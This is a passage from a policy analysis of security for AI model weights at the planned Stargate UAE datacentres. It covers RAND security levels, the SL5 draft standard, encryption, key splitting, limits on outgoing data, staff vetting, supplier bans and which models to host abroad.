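The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible.

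The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that has consulted security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, wants to make SL5 security possible by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group's first draft, describes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Some of the defences, such as shielding that keeps radio signals in, have to be part of the building. The first two buildings of Stargate UAE were already under construction when the draft appeared in March 2026, so they probably do not meet the standard.

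AI companies do not publicly state which security level they have reached, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Some do say which attackers they are trying to stop. Anthropic described a goal of roughly SL3 when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, saying its new protections were aimed at criminals and most other non-state attackers, but not at states that specifically targeted the company.

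The best evidence about a foreign site comes from a visit by CSIS researchers to a G42 and Microsoft datacentre in the UAE in late 2024. Company representatives told them that the site's security matched normal American commercial standards. The researchers saw nothing to contradict this, but could not judge how well the site would withstand an attack by a state. G42 said it had adopted more than 100 measures from NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. Thiergart and colleagues base their SL5 draft on the same catalogue, so sites that use the catalogue can have very different levels of security.

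### Encryption and keys

Datacentres routinely encrypt weights in storage and on the network, but an ordinary chip has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing can hide the weights from the datacentre's operator even while the model runs. The chip first sends the model's owner a signed statement of its identity and software. If both are correct, the owner releases the key, and the chip decrypts the weights inside a protected area.

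Security features built into the chips would be the best protection against a hostile host if the chips could resist physical attack. Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial chip protections do not cover such attacks, and that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor for part of their security. A host state that controlled the building could spend as long as it wanted attacking the hardware.

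A company can also split the key that unlocks stored weights between two people. If the key is a number K, one person holds a random number R and the other holds K − R, with the subtraction wrapping around like the hours on a clock. Neither number alone reveals anything about K, but adding them in the same way gives K. This protection depends on the host being unable to compel both people, so at least one should live outside the country. OpenAI could then refuse to unlock a stored copy after a takeover. Splitting the key does not protect weights that the chips have already decrypted.

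### Limits on outgoing data

Weights are much larger than most of the data a datacentre needs to send out, so a limit on outgoing data can slow a theft. If a model takes up S bytes and the connection carries r bits per second, copying it takes

t = 8 × S / r seconds.

Transferring one terabyte over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 13 minutes. At one megabit per second, it would take 93 days, which gives the owner far more time to notice.

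Capping a site's outgoing data is a difficult way to prevent theft because a site serving customers has to send out a lot of data. Suppose each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second and each token takes four bytes. A site with 100,000 chips then needs 3.2 gigabits per second for its answers alone, and a thief who used all of that capacity could copy the model in 42 minutes. If every 72-chip system had its own limit, copying the model through one of them would take 40 days. But a thief who controlled all the systems could send a different piece through each and still finish in 42 minutes.

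Limits therefore work better for training, which sends out little data until the model is finished. For inference, Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing legitimate traffic, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such limits were useful or practical. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to use them, which suggests they are practical in at least some form. They work only if the host can't tamper with the equipment that enforces them, and they don't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building.

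### Staff and suppliers

The SL5 draft requires two approved people to be present in the most sensitive rooms at all times and to escort anyone without approval. It has five levels of vetting, and the top ones include interviews with the employee and with references. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet people well enough without government help.

Vetting is harder in the UAE because many workers come from other countries, so an American company would depend on several foreign governments for workers' records. Companies also vet mainly for people who might betray their employer, but the host government can still pressure a loyal technician whose residence permit depends on it.

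Supplier bans are meant to keep out tampered equipment. RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) covers the whole supply chain, including the air conditioners. A ban on Chinese equipment closes one route for Chinese intelligence, but leaves the site exposed if the host's own suppliers are untrustworthy. In Abu Dhabi, the builder belongs to G42 and so answers to the UAE's national security adviser. OpenAI could bring in its own builders for the most sensitive rooms, but it would lose some of the speed that makes Abu Dhabi attractive.

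### Security terms for Stargate UAE

In May 2025 the UAE's ambassador in Washington promised that Emirati organisations would follow "extensive physical and cybersecurity protocols" (Combs, 2025, *UAE ambassador promotes technology security of AI acceleration plans with US*). G42's version of these protocols is its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of controls for sites with American chips. G42 says this system will govern the chips licensed in November 2025 (AAP, *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*).

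G42 has published an outline of the controls, and OpenAI has published its conditions for projects abroad. Two further terms come only from unnamed sources in a June 2025 Reuters report, carried in The New Arab's *US-UAE multi-billion dollar AI data campus deal not finalised*.

| Term | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI approves everyone with access to its models | OpenAI | Published, for all its foreign projects |
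| OpenAI reviews the risks before it deploys a new model | OpenAI | Published, for all its foreign projects |
| Staff screening, access controls, activity logs and separation of systems | G42 | Published in outline |
| Continuous tracking of where the chips are and what they are used for | G42 | Published as an intention |
| No Chinese technology at the site | The New Arab | Reported as likely |
| Limits on employing Chinese nationals | The New Arab | Reported as likely |

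Official accounts differ on how far the tracking system has progressed. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes a pilot that tracks every token and workload. According to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), the US State Department said in spring 2026 that G42 and its partners were still "exploring" the system, although the Regulated Technology Environment was already operational. Such tracking would be better at detecting a barred customer than at detecting that someone had copied a model's weights.

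The July 2026 rule has also made it less clear who can enforce G42's controls. G42 describes them as a way to meet its licence obligations, but it no longer needs a licence for AI chips. It still has a good reason to keep them. If it has not become an American company by April 2027, it will have to apply for a new approval, and a weak security record would count against it.

### Choosing which models to host

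A company can limit its possible loss by keeping its most valuable models at home. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of some advanced weights, but BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so where to keep the models now seems to be largely the company's decision. OpenAI says that some advanced models may be too risky to host at certain sites. Brookings wants the US government to determine which kinds of AI work are acceptable in which countries.

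Models that anyone can already download carry no risk of theft. A company could keep its other models at home until it has better ones. A G42 executive told CSIS that the United States could reserve the newest chips for itself for about six months, and companies could do the same with models. Hosting a smaller model abroad would also limit the loss from theft if that model is less capable, though its weights are quicker to copy.

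Customers may, however, pay less for an older or smaller model. With a variable cost of 30 cents per chip-hour, a fall in price from $4 to $3 would raise the break-even utilisation of the 100-megawatt example site from 62 to 85 percent. OpenAI could serve its newest model to Emirati users from the United States, which would add a little over a tenth of a second to each reply. The delay would be fine for a chatbot, but banks and hospitals that must keep their data in the country could not use a model hosted abroad, and they are among the customers with the most reason to want a local datacentre.

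Training a leading model abroad carries the greatest risk, because it exposes the weights before release along with much of the code used to make them. It is also hard to reconcile with the UAE's plan to spread datacentres across the country as protection against missiles. The SL5 draft requires each group of machines with access to protected weights to be in one facility, and large data transfers between facilities to be carried by hand on encrypted drives. Under these rules, training one model across several sites might be impossible.

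For Stargate UAE, running models that OpenAI has already released is probably the best compromise. A thief would get a model that the public can already use, but could run it without its restrictions. However, a site that does no training needs many more customers to keep its chips in use, which raises the risk of idle capacity.

### Know-how

People can also pass on what they know about building models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to obtain this knowledge and notes that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen is sometimes enough. Encryption and limits on outgoing data offer little protection against that. Some transfer is lawful and deliberate, since host governments want their engineers to learn from joint projects such as Stargate UAE. US export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export to that person's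 country. The Federal Register notice of July 2026 lets approved organisations in the UAE share more of this technology with Emirati nationals without a licence. An American company can keep its training methods and research teams at home while teaching local staff to run and repair a large cluster, but it can't stop those staff from using what they have learned in their next job.
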